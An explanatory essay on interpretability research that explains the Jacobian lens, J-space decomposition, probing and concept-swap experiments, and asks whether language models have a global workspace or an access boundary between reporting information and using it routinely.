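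Everyday examples of unconscious reasoning usually involve a process that people can't report, working on information that they can. Rosenthal cites work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people made up explanations of their own mental states and what had caused them. Someone might choose a coat because of where it hangs and sincerely say that she liked the fabric. She can't report that the coat's position influenced her, but she can report the position itself. A solution that suddenly comes to mind is better evidence of unreported steps, but we can't tell from it how many steps there were, or whether the person could have reported them if asked at the time.

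The negative result from masked digits is also weaker evidence than it seems. Experimenters make stimuli unreportable mainly by making them brief or suppressing them, which also weakens the signal, so the weak signal could explain the result. They could compare seen and unseen stimuli of equal strength, and Michel and Lau think blindsight shows that signal strength and conscious perception can vary separately. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* questions this approach by comparing it to studying the effects of height among people whose bones are the same length, which is impossible because taller people just are people with longer bones. If a strong signal is part of what makes perception conscious, holding its strength constant may likewise remove most of what researchers want to study.

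The human experiments lack a strong, lasting representation that is cut off only from report. Masking can't produce this kind of representation, which might support a long chain of reasoning. Researchers can look for one more easily in a language model, because they can follow a calculation through the layers whether or not the model can state its intermediate results.

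## How can report, reasoning and control be tested separately in a model?

Researchers compare report, reasoning and control in a model by giving it different tasks that use the same information. They choose one variable, such as the language of a passage, and check that the model represents it. They then alter the representation and see which outputs change. If the model reports a different language but continues the passage as before, its report depends on something they altered, but they don't yet have evidence that its writing does.

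### Four tasks for one variable

A suitable variable is implied but not stated in the text, affects several tasks, and has clear alternatives. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the language of a short passage. The Spanish passage never contains the word "Spanish", and the researchers try to make the model treat the passage as French. They ask it to continue the passage, name the language, or answer questions that depend on the language. Adding an instruction whose outcome depends on the language would test control as well.

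| Use | Task after a Spanish passage | Output if the model treats the passage as French |
|---|---|---|
| Routine processing | Continue the passage | French text |
| Instructed action | Copy the word "window", in capitals if the passage is in French and in lower case if it is in Spanish | WINDOW |
| Flexible inference | Name a famous author who wrote in the language | Victor Hugo |
| Direct question | Name the language | French |

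The instructed action also produces text, but the text doesn't name the language. The rule about capitals is arbitrary, so the model is unlikely to follow it out of habit. Researchers can reverse the rule on half of the trials in case the model tends to write in capitals anyway. They also need to run each task separately, because otherwise the model could use an answer it has already given, as a blindsight patient can use his own guess.

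### Is the variable represented?

Researchers can use a linear probe to test whether a model's residual stream h contains information about a passage's language. They record h for many passages and label each passage "Spanish" or "French". They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for Spanish and negative for French. If the probe also classifies new passages correctly, the language is decodable from h, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

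With thousands of numbers in each vector, a probe can also score well by memorising labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Suppose a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones. The 97% is weak evidence about the model, because the probe can do almost as well by memorising. It would be much stronger evidence if the probe had scored only 55% on the random labels.

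The choice of test items also matters. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three open models to detect a person's role in a sentence, such as whether the doctor or the nurse is acting in "the doctor treated the nurse". Probes applied at the end of the sentence were right about 98% of the time for pairs of people seen in training. For a new pair, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this reversal to the probing set-up. Even so, the 98% isn't good evidence that the models have one direction for "the person acting" that applies to everybody.

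### How the Jacobian lens works

To alter a variable, researchers need to know which direction in the residual stream represents it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary without labelled examples.

It starts from a small change to the residual stream h at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and affects the final residual stream at position t and at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effects are roughly proportional to its size. A matrix called the Jacobian can then describe them, by giving the change in each entry of the final vector per unit change in each entry of h. Researchers average this matrix over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand samples of text:

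J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], where t′ ≥ t and E means the average.

To read a particular h, they multiply it by J_l, which estimates its average effect on the final residual stream. They then apply the steps the model itself uses to produce output:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The readout consists of the tokens with the highest numbers. Each row of W_U J_l is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector.

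Averaging over contexts separates a disposition to say a word from the effects of one context. Suppose a push in some direction changes the score of "Spanish" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, and the score of "Madrid" by 4, −3 and −1. The average change is 2 for "Spanish" and 0 for "Madrid". The score of "Madrid" may have risen by 4 in the first context because the model was about to name a city there, but that effect cancels out in the average.

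The average also includes effects on later positions, so a J-lens vector can be active long before the model says the word. In one experiment, researchers told a model that they might have implanted a thought, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read their question. The model named lightning partway through its reply, when it had to say what the thought was about.

One could instead fit a regression that predicts the final residual stream from h. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* argues that this would also pick up whatever the model usually works out later in similar contexts. The Jacobian stays closer to what h contains now, because it measures the effect of a tiny change to h, which barely alters that later processing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the lens as a first-order estimate of how activations affect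 expected future output. But an average effect may not hold for a particular passage, so a readout of "Spanish" doesn't yet show that the model is using that representation.

### Separating the J-space from the rest

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any h. The J-space therefore includes only combinations of a few of them:

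h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + remainder.

The weights a₁ to a_k can't be negative, and k is usually no more than 25. An algorithm finds a good combination by adding one vector at a time and adjusting the weights. The weighted sum is the J-space component of h. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

With this decomposition, researchers can test a direction that they found without the lens. They can record the activations when a model is about to discuss a concept, subtract the average for other concepts, and split the result into its J-space component and the remainder. In an experiment where the model had to name an item it had thought of, swapping the J-space components brought the new item into its top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size.

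### Swapping one concept for another

Suppose v_s is the J-lens vector for "Spanish" and v_t is the one for "French". Researchers put the two side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each is in h:

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which allows for any overlap between the two directions. Then they exchange the two amounts:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the entries of c. For example, let h = (5, 1, 7), with "Spanish" along the first axis and "French" along the second. Then c = (5, 1) and σ(c) = (1, 5), so the swap adds −4 to the first entry and 4 to the second. The result is (1, 5, 7), and the third entry hasn't changed.

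Researchers can show that a model uses a representation by swapping it for another, but not by probing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a representation that merely reflects a decision to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout and in the answer. When they swapped the representation of "Soccer" for that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so its report depended on the representation they had changed.

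A swap can also succeed without the model inferring anything from the language. If the vector for "French" overlaps with the one for "Victor Hugo", it may bring in the answer directly. Researchers can check for this by also swapping the vectors for the writers and comparing the layers at which each swap works. If the model infers the writer from the language, the language swap should take effect in earlier layers.

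Researchers also have to decide where to make the swap. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens averages over positions, so it doesn't specify which tokens to edit. An edit to only some tokens can affect the answer only through attention. If researchers edit the question but not the passage, the model may still get "Spanish" from the passage. Later layers may also restore the original concept, so researchers often repeat the swap across a band of layers. They should use the same positions and layers for all four tasks, or differences between the tasks may come from where they made the edit.

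### When a swap changes nothing

If a swap has no effect, the process may not use the variable, or the researchers may have changed the wrong direction. In a test of general facts, swapping one country for another put the new country's answer first on 42 of 48 trials, while the same procedure with number words succeeded on 0 of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use directions for them that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

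In another experiment, a swap clearly failed because of the directions used. Researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model answered "Russian". Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, did not change the answer to "German". The researchers then made a direction for each whole name from activations recorded just before the name was due to appear, and swapping these directions did change the answer.

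A swap can also give a null result when h contains little of either concept, because both entries of c are then close to zero and exchanging them hardly changes h. This is likely for the character count in a line of text, since numbers were absent from the top of the readout while the model was only breaking lines. Researchers should report the size of V(σ(c) − c) for each task. If it is small, they can add a fixed amount of the new direction instead.

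Researchers can also replace the whole residual stream at the edited positions with one recorded from a French passage. If the model then continues in French, but swapping the two directions did not make it do so, the language information it uses for writing is at those positions but outside those two directions. If it still writes Spanish, they may have edited the wrong positions or layers.

### What the lens can miss

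The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so the idea of blackmail may appear in the readout as "black", and some concepts have no short name. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, adds that words with several meanings are ambiguous in the readout. These problems affect reading the model's state, but according to the outside review, errors in the vectors will probably do more harm in interventions. Removing a noisy vector removes only part of the concept, and a stronger edit adds more of the noise.

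The readout doesn't show how concepts relate either. "Doctor", "nurse" and "treat" could all be active whether the doctor treated the nurse or the nurse treated the doctor. When Dawlah and colleagues gave their probes only the J-space component, accuracy on the person's role fell to 57–59%, slightly worse than with a random subspace of the same dimension. But in one of the three models, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The J-space may therefore help track roles in that model, even though the list of words doesn't show them.

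J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, either because these layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the lens fails to find it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a change to the calculation that gives clearer readouts in these layers and finds some concepts that the J-lens misses, which suggests that the noise is at least partly due to the lens. So if a swap in an early layer has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

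### Controls

Any large enough change to h could disrupt a model, so researchers compare the swap with random changes of the same size. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) describes a simple way to make one, which is to draw a random vector, remove any part that lies along the direction of interest, and scale the rest to the same length. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding random directions had no clear effect on how often a model declined to answer, unlike adding the direction being tested, but the researchers ran this control only once. Using the same number of directions doesn't guarantee a change of the same size. In one model that Dawlah and colleagues studied, removing J-lens directions changed the residual stream about five times as much as removing an equal number of random ones.

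Comparing a concept's direction with a random one is an easy test to pass, because most random directions don't represent anything in the model. A harder test compares it with the direction for a real concept that is irrelevant to the text. Dawlah and colleagues found a direction that strongly shifted one model's answers about who was acting, while a random direction of the same size barely moved them. But when they measured whether adding such directions changed how a model assigned the roles, directions for people who weren't in the sentence had about as much effect. For the Spanish passage, researchers could swap "Italian" for "Polish" and check that the model still reports "Spanish".

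The tasks also need to be equally difficult. Suppose a model gives "Spanish" a probability of 60% and "French" 40% when asked to name the language, but gives Spanish words 99.9% and French words 0.1% when it continues the passage. The log-odds in favour of Spanish (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 0.4 for the report and 6.9 for the continuation. If the swap lowers both by 2, the probability of Spanish falls to 17% for the report and 99.3% for the continuation. The model now usually answers "French" but still almost always continues in Spanish, although the swap changed the log-odds equally in both tasks. Researchers should therefore match the starting probabilities or compare changes in log-odds.

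Researchers should test report with both open questions and forced choices. A model may answer "I'm not sure" to an open question but reliably choose the right language from two options, much as a person does when they are cautious about what they report. Naming the options can also influence the model. In some tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of the readout on most trials. Researchers should therefore name both languages, vary their order, and ask the open question in a separate run.

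The wording of a task can matter as much as its format. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to silently track the width of some lines, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers in the readout were correct, depending on how they phrased the instruction. A test that uses only one wording could therefore make the same model look good or bad at control, depending on which wording is chosen.

Finally, the test needs a positive control showing that the swap can change some output of the model. Dawlah and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors of people such as "doctor" and "nurse", and required the probability of the other person to change by at least 0.05. It changed by less than 0.005 in all three models, so the control failed. They accept that their other edits may also have been too weak to change how the models assigned roles.

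J-lens vectors affect output in many models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 models by adding a word's vector about halfway through the layers. In 18 of them, this made the word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, it worked for 52% of the words at that depth but 98.7% in a later layer. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that on two small, older models the J-lens did worse at almost every layer than the logit lens, which applies W_U without the Jacobian. Researchers therefore need a positive control for each model and each range of layers they edit.

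### How much can eight passages show?

Suppose researchers test eight passages, as in the language experiment, and a swap changes 8 of 8 reports and 0 of 8 continuations. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero for both results, which is absurd with so few trials. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. When none of n outputs change, it runs from 0 to

z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 8, the upper limit is 3.84 / 11.84, or about 32%. By symmetry, the interval for 8 of 8 runs from about 68% to 100%.

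The two intervals are far apart, so the tasks almost certainly differ. Each passage appears in both tasks, so researchers can also compare its two results directly. If the swap were equally likely to change either output, the chance of all eight differences going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. But the estimate of each rate is imprecise, and the swap might change almost a third of continuations.

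Asking more questions about the same passages wouldn't help much. Asking for an author, a greeting and a currency gives 24 answers, but they come from only eight passages, and anything unusual about one passage may affect all three of its answers. Researchers would need at least 73 passages, with no change in any continuation, to bring the upper limit for continuations below 5%. Even then, the model might be using language information that the swap didn't reach to continue the passages, so researchers would also need to replace the whole residual stream as a check.

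## Does the residual stream make all information in a transformer globally available?

When a swap changes what a model reports but not what it writes, researchers may take the difference as a sign of an access boundary. Someone could object that a transformer can't have such a boundary, because all its layers work on the same vector. If this is right, a model can use any information it holds for any purpose, and a failed swap only shows that the researchers edited the wrong thing.

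### The triviality argument

Suppose layer 20 of a model adds the information that a passage is in Spanish to the residual stream. Every later layer receives this information as part of its input. Each of those layers also has many attention heads, each with its own weights, which can carry the information to every later position in the text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes what attention heads add to the residual stream as globally available to later layers, though only within a single pass through the layers.

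A brain keeps most information out of its workspace, but according to this argument, a transformer broadcasts everything it computes. It would have access to everything it represents, because representing something in the residual stream would make it available everywhere.

### Is the residual stream a workspace?

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long list what workspace theory requires of a system. The system must have specialised modules that work in parallel. A workspace must connect these modules and send its contents to all of them, and its limited capacity must create a bottleneck. What enters the workspace must also depend on what is already there.

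The residual stream seems to meet several of these conditions if we count attention heads and feed-forward layers as the modules. It has fewer dimensions than the layers that read from it and write to it, which looks like a bottleneck. Attention heads in later layers can use its contents at any position, which looks like broadcast. Each layer's output depends on what the stream already contains, which looks like selection.

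The residual stream has as many dimensions as the vectors that enter the first layer, so it doesn't force the model to leave anything out. It also only partly matches broadcast. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) requires representations to compete for entry to a workspace, which then broadcasts them back to sufficiently many modules. Within one pass, a transformer layer never receives anything back from the later layers that use its output.

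The missing bottleneck matters less for whether information is accessible than for how closely a transformer resembles the brain. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) notes that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace, but questions whether an AI system would need one of limited capacity. Humans may need a selective workspace only because too much information would overload the brain. Block's definition of access doesn't mention a capacity limit. Researchers can also treat these conditions as evidence rather than as a checklist. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), Butlin, Long and colleagues derive indicators from theories of consciousness and use them to adjust their estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious.

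So showing that the residual stream isn't a proper workspace isn't enough to answer the triviality argument, because someone defending the argument can drop the word "workspace" and still insist that every later layer receives everything.

### Readable and read

The argument fails because a component can receive a vector without using everything in it. For example, a model with a three-dimensional residual stream might represent one feature as a = (1, 0, 0) and another as b = (0, 1, 0). When both are present, the stream is a + b = (1, 1, 0). Four later components each take the dot product of the stream with their own weights, and each responds to a feature if that feature contributes more than 0.5 to the result.

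| Reader's weights | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

All four components receive the whole vector, and a linear probe could recover either feature perfectly, but a drives three of the components and b drives only one. A feature that can be recovered from the vector may still go unused, because the weights of the later components determine whether they read it.

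The stream may not keep a feature either. Layers can only add to the stream, but if it holds (1, 1, 0), with a in the first entry and b in the second, a layer that adds (0, −1, 0) erases b and leaves (1, 0, 0). An attention head multiplies the vector by a matrix before passing it to later positions. If the matrix keeps only the first entry, the head passes on a but not b.

The number of readers a signal drives depends on its strength as well as its direction. If b were ten times larger, it would contribute 1 to the third reader and drive two readers instead of one. But the number of readers is a poor measure of access, for the same reason that the number of processes is a poor measure in blindsight. The three readers of a might all help to place line breaks, while the only reader of b might start a chain of inference that serves dozens of tasks.

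Something similar happens when a real model recalls facts. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, describes in his commentary how a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up many facts about the player, including basketball and Chicago, before the rest of the sentence determines which ones are relevant. Attention later retrieves "basketball". If the sentence had been about his city instead, the fact about basketball could have remained accessible at the earlier position without being accessed or affecting the answer.

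Nanda expects models to use a consistent direction for a concept that many circuits produce and read, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. But if only one circuit produces some information and only one other circuit uses it, the two can use a direction of their own. Training would not push other circuits to read that direction.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show that a trained network can have a broadcast channel and hardly use it. They built small networks whose modules exchange information through a learned workspace. In their main design, one module can read only who holds each object, and another only where each person is. The network needs both to answer "Where is the football?"

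Cutting the channel shows whether the network depends on it, but not what the module that answers does with the message. It might look up the person's location in its own records, or it might repeat an answer that the other module had already worked out. So He and Wu replaced the message with one from a different story. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The three possible computations now give different answers:

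| Answer after the replacement | What the answering module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the new message |
| Kitchen | Repeated the other story's answer |
| Hospital | Combined "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is |

In the four main models, the replacement produced the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. But when the researchers let a single module read all the records, the trained model barely used its broadcast. Two other models differed only in their training data, yet one repeated answers while the other combined information. Neither their accuracy nor the effect of cutting the channel showed which was which. These networks are tiny, with 6.9 million parameters in the main design, but they are enough to refute the claim that a shared channel guarantees general use.

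### Information that arrives too late

Even a layer with suitable weights can't use a result that a later layer computes. Suppose a model has 80 layers and looks up facts about countries in layers 20 to 40, but only identifies a passage as being about Peru at layer 50. The 30 remaining layers all receive this information, but the layers that could have supplied Peru's capital have already run.

Attention doesn't solve the problem, because layers 20 to 40 at the next position can't read the result from layer 50 either. The model has the country's name and can look up its capital, but it can't combine the two unless it writes "Peru" and reads it back as a new token, or its later layers contain a second copy of the lookup.

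This limits the triviality argument even if we accept its assumptions. In this model, 75 later layers could read information that first appears in layer 5, but only one could read information that first appears in layer 79. In He and Wu's main networks, modules write messages in four rounds for each word of the answer. The last round is an extreme case because no module ever reads its messages, so the researchers could replace one of them as a control.

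### Which information do models broadcast most?

If readers differ in what they respond to, some kinds of information may have many more readers than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues tested whether J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make a model more likely to say particular tokens, have many more readers than other directions.

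They first measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a direction v. If F is the block's output, then

gain(v) = length of F(v) / median length of F(r),

where r stands for random directions of the same length as v. A random direction therefore typically has a gain of 1. The J-lens vectors also had a gain of about 1 in the early layers, but it rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. The directions that individual neurons in the preceding feed-forward block write to had a gain near 1 throughout.

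A gain of 10 could come from a few neurons that respond very strongly, so it doesn't by itself show that many neurons respond to the direction. A separate analysis of the model's weights found that directions aligned with the J-space connect to neurons more broadly as well as more strongly. The gain also measures the response to a direction in isolation, but in ordinary text the block's response may depend on the rest of the vector.

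Gurnee and colleagues then looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and faithfully from one position to another. They set the output of the best 1% of heads in the middle layers to zero and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads from those layers.

| Measure | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
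| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | No drop |

Removing the chosen heads impaired the model's reports of an injected concept far more than removing random heads did, while its ordinary predictions hardly changed. If the model broadcast all information equally, the two removals should have done about the same damage. The result is good causal evidence that particular parts of the model carry the information it needs for this kind of report. But report is only one use of information, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many other uses depend on the same heads. The swaps in the previous section are more direct evidence of broad use, because changing the represented country changed the model's answers to general questions about it.

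### Did the lens select for influence?

Butlin and his co-authors worry that researchers may find J-lens vectors influential because of how the lens selects them. It selects directions that affect the model's output, and these are likely to have large effects inside the model too.

A simple calculation shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose a stream has 100 dimensions, the later layers multiply the first by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged, and a token's score depends equally on all 100 dimensions at the end. To find the token's direction at the earlier layer, the lens multiplies the token's weights by the same factors, which gives (10, 1, 1, …, 1). A vector in this direction becomes about 7.1 times longer as it passes through the later layers, while a random vector usually becomes less than 1.5 times longer. The token's direction has a high gain because it points mostly along the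 dimension that the later layers amplify, although nothing in the example resembles a workspace.

The real measurement covers one feed-forward block, not the whole path to the output, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the tenfold gain comes from selection. Gurnee and colleagues ran a control that helps a little, measuring the gain of directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many features with only a few active at once. The features most aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, which exceeded that of the J-lens vectors in the early part of the middle layers. The gain of the least aligned half stayed near 1.

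Sparse autoencoders don't select directions for their effect on the output, so high gain isn't confined to vectors that the lens constructed. But the researchers still used the lens to sort the features, which could also favour influential ones. For the attention heads, they also rotated all the J-lens vectors together at random, which preserves the angles between them. No comparably distinctive heads carried the rotated vectors. This rules out an explanation based on the geometry of the set, but it doesn't resolve the worry about selection.

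### How much can the J-space hold?

The residual stream as a whole has no obvious bottleneck, but part of it might. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by finding the point at which adding another to the J-space component helped no more than adding a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical number was about 25.

Twenty-five vectors needn't represent 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time, and this number didn't grow as the list went on. Any single layer contained only one or two. When the words all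 belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet.

The counting rule partly builds in a limit, since at most 25 tokens can be in the top 25 at any one layer. But six is far below what the rule allows, and the researchers found the same pattern with other cut-offs. The change of topic is better evidence of competition. After eight animals, a single colour filled the readout with colour words. Earlier words from a category could stay in the readout as long as that category continued, so they disappeared because of the new category, not just because time had passed.

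*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents the J-space as a partial answer to the objection that transformers have no bottleneck. Dehaene and Naccache say the J-space's limit is looser than that of the human workspace, which they describe as attending to only one representation at a time. In one experiment, the model could hold two concepts at the same position, but had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding an unrelated concept.

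Butlin and his co-authors doubt that these counts measure the capacity of whatever the model actually uses, because a count of single-token vectors may include one concept several times and miss another.

A word that drops out of the J-space may still be accessible, even though the model isn't accessing it. A person who stops holding a word in mind may forget it within seconds, but a model's attention can return to the position where it read the word and retrieve what earlier layers computed there. The limit applies to what the model has in general use at one position, and is weak evidence of how much it could bring back into use.

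### A sudden switch in the middle layers

Workspace theorists also expect information to enter suddenly, through ignition. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by giving a model a word that was partly one country and partly another. Where a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" needed a country, they used the mixture

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

where e_A and e_B are the input vectors for the two countries. They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the residual stream had moved from its state for country B, which counts as 0, towards its state for country A, which counts as 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

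In the early layers, the position varied smoothly with the mixture, so an input that was 40% country A gave a state roughly 40% of the way towards country A. From about layer 38, a third of the way through the model, the state was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the mixture crossed a threshold. Meaningful J-lens readouts begin at about the same depth. The most ambiguous inputs gave a state close to one country in some sentences and close to the other in others, but rarely in between.

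This is a striking parallel with ignition, and the main measurement doesn't depend on the lens. But the whole residual stream switched, although the switch developed somewhat sooner in the J-space. The result may therefore reflect how middle layers treat ambiguous input in general. Janiak and colleagues had already found such abrupt boundaries in the middle layers of other models when they blended one input into another. The experiment also doesn't show that more processes use the country after the switch than before, since a model could settle an ambiguity abruptly and then use the answer for only one task.

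Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, used linear probes to look for sudden transitions in 11 models. He trained a probe at every layer for tasks such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across layers. The average steepness was 113.1 for the real tasks and 11.8 when he shuffled the labels. His formula for the width of the transition, 4.39 divided by the steepness, gives about 0.04 layers for a steepness of 113.1. The measurements are a whole layer apart, so this width can only indicate that accuracy jumped between neighbouring layers.

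The theory also predicts that the response will rise sharply as a stimulus gradually gets stronger, whereas the index measures how accuracy rises across layers. Rahbar did vary the strength of the input and expected stronger signals to produce steeper curves, but the results didn't confirm this. His probes also show where a property becomes easy to read, but not whether the model reads it. The experiment with mixed countries is better evidence of something like ignition.

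### A set, a stream or a workspace?

The evidence supports some claims about language models much better than others. Butlin and his co-authors separate three that are easy to run together:

- **Privileged set:** some of the model's representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible control.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
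- **Full workspace:** the unified stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts to them, as workspace theory describes.

They think the evidence strongly supports a privileged set of representations. But a model could have such a set without a stream. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each and little influence between them. The lens could find both kinds, because both make the model more likely to say certain words.

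The J-space shows signs of a stream, since words from a new category displace those from an old one and earlier contents shape later ones. For example, when the model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout shows 21, then 42, then 49. The attention heads that carry J-lens vectors might also be a shared mechanism. However, the researchers scored those heads on averages over many vectors, so each head might carry only some of them, or carry them imperfectly. Nobody has yet explained how information enters the J-space, so it is hard to tell whether one mechanism or many control entry.

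The evidence for a full workspace is weaker still, because Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules. In a brain made of modules, broadcast is global if it reaches all of them. A language model may consist of many overlapping circuits of very different sizes, which makes "global" hard to define because there is no agreed list of which circuits a broadcast would have to reach.

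A model has an access boundary if it can use some of its information in ways that it can't use the rest. A privileged set of information is enough for this, even without a full workspace or a unified stream, provided the set isn't just a product of how researchers looked for it.

### Which kind of global availability can researchers test?

Information is globally available in a trivial sense if every later layer receives it. Everything in the residual stream meets this standard until another layer cancels it, so the standard can't distinguish information the model accesses from the rest. This availability can still explain why a transformer can learn new uses for information without new connections, since later layers already receive the information and could learn to read it.

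In one testable sense, information is globally available if changing it changes the outcome of many different tasks, including tasks for which the model has no ready-made routine. To avoid testing only directions selected by the lens, researchers could find the direction for a piece of information without it, for example by averaging activations from many passages about the same thing. They could then compare that direction with others that affect the final residual stream equally strongly but don't correspond to any word. If only the word-like directions affect a wide range of tasks, the strength of their effect on the residual stream doesn't fully explain their influence.

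Researchers could adapt the method He and Wu used for the football to test the language of a passage. They could give a model a Spanish passage with an invented rule that Spanish speakers get a red ticket and French speakers a blue one. They would then replace the model's representation of the language with one from a French passage, where the rule gives French speakers a green ticket. If the model answered "red", the replacement had no effect on the answer. If it answered "green", the replacement had also carried over the answer from the French passage. If it answered "blue", the model had combined the new language with the rule in front of it. If the model did this for many unfamiliar rules, the language would be available for general use. A character count could be in the same residual stream and reach the same layers, but still fail all of these tests.

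## Which information do models use only for one routine task?

A model may use the character count only to break lines. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments on this kind of information in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one about the language of a passage and one about the width of its lines. In each, the researchers compared ordinary text continuation with answering questions that depend on the same variable.

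### The language of a passage

The researchers used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The model had to continue the passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name its language, or answer a question that depended on the language. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
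|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language switches | Yes | Yes |

For the last question, the researchers had put a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model detected it by comparing each sentence with the language named in its J-space, the swap should have made the French sentence seem to belong. The model still noticed it. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the language the model named and the inferences it drew on essentially every trial, but had little effect on how it continued the passage or whether it detected the sentence in a different language.

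"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four kinds of task, so its appearance while the model continues a passage is weak evidence that it keeps the model writing in Spanish.

Detecting the switch isn't routine in the way continuing the text is, because the model answers an explicit question in words. But it can answer without naming a language, just as a listener can hear a wrong note without being able to name the key. The experiment separates questions that require the model to identify the language from tasks it can do by other means, such as detecting a mismatch when the French sentence begins.

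The main weakness is that the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so continuing the passage may still depend on the J-space at the passage's own positions. The result still shows that naming the language and continuing the passage depend on different representations or different positions, because the same swap changed only one of them.

### The width of a line

The second experiment used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, and the swap covered every position. The researchers asked the model to continue the text, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number.

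In one example, the model continued the text and broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared near the top of the readout anywhere in the prompt. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46", which the same swap changed to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions and the model answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". The other passages showed the same pattern.

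The swap should have turned 46 into 66, so the answer of 65 may mean that the model drew on several neighbouring numbers. The first-letter question is a coarser test, because "forty" and "fifty" both begin with F. But it shows that numbers can appear in the readout when the model isn't about to output one, so the lens isn't just detecting the upcoming answer.

The swap did not move the line breaks, but this adds little evidence beyond the absence of numbers from the readout, because there was almost nothing to swap. The two experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. In the first, the J-space contained the language, but the researchers edited only some positions. In the second, they edited every position, but the J-space contained no count during the routine task.

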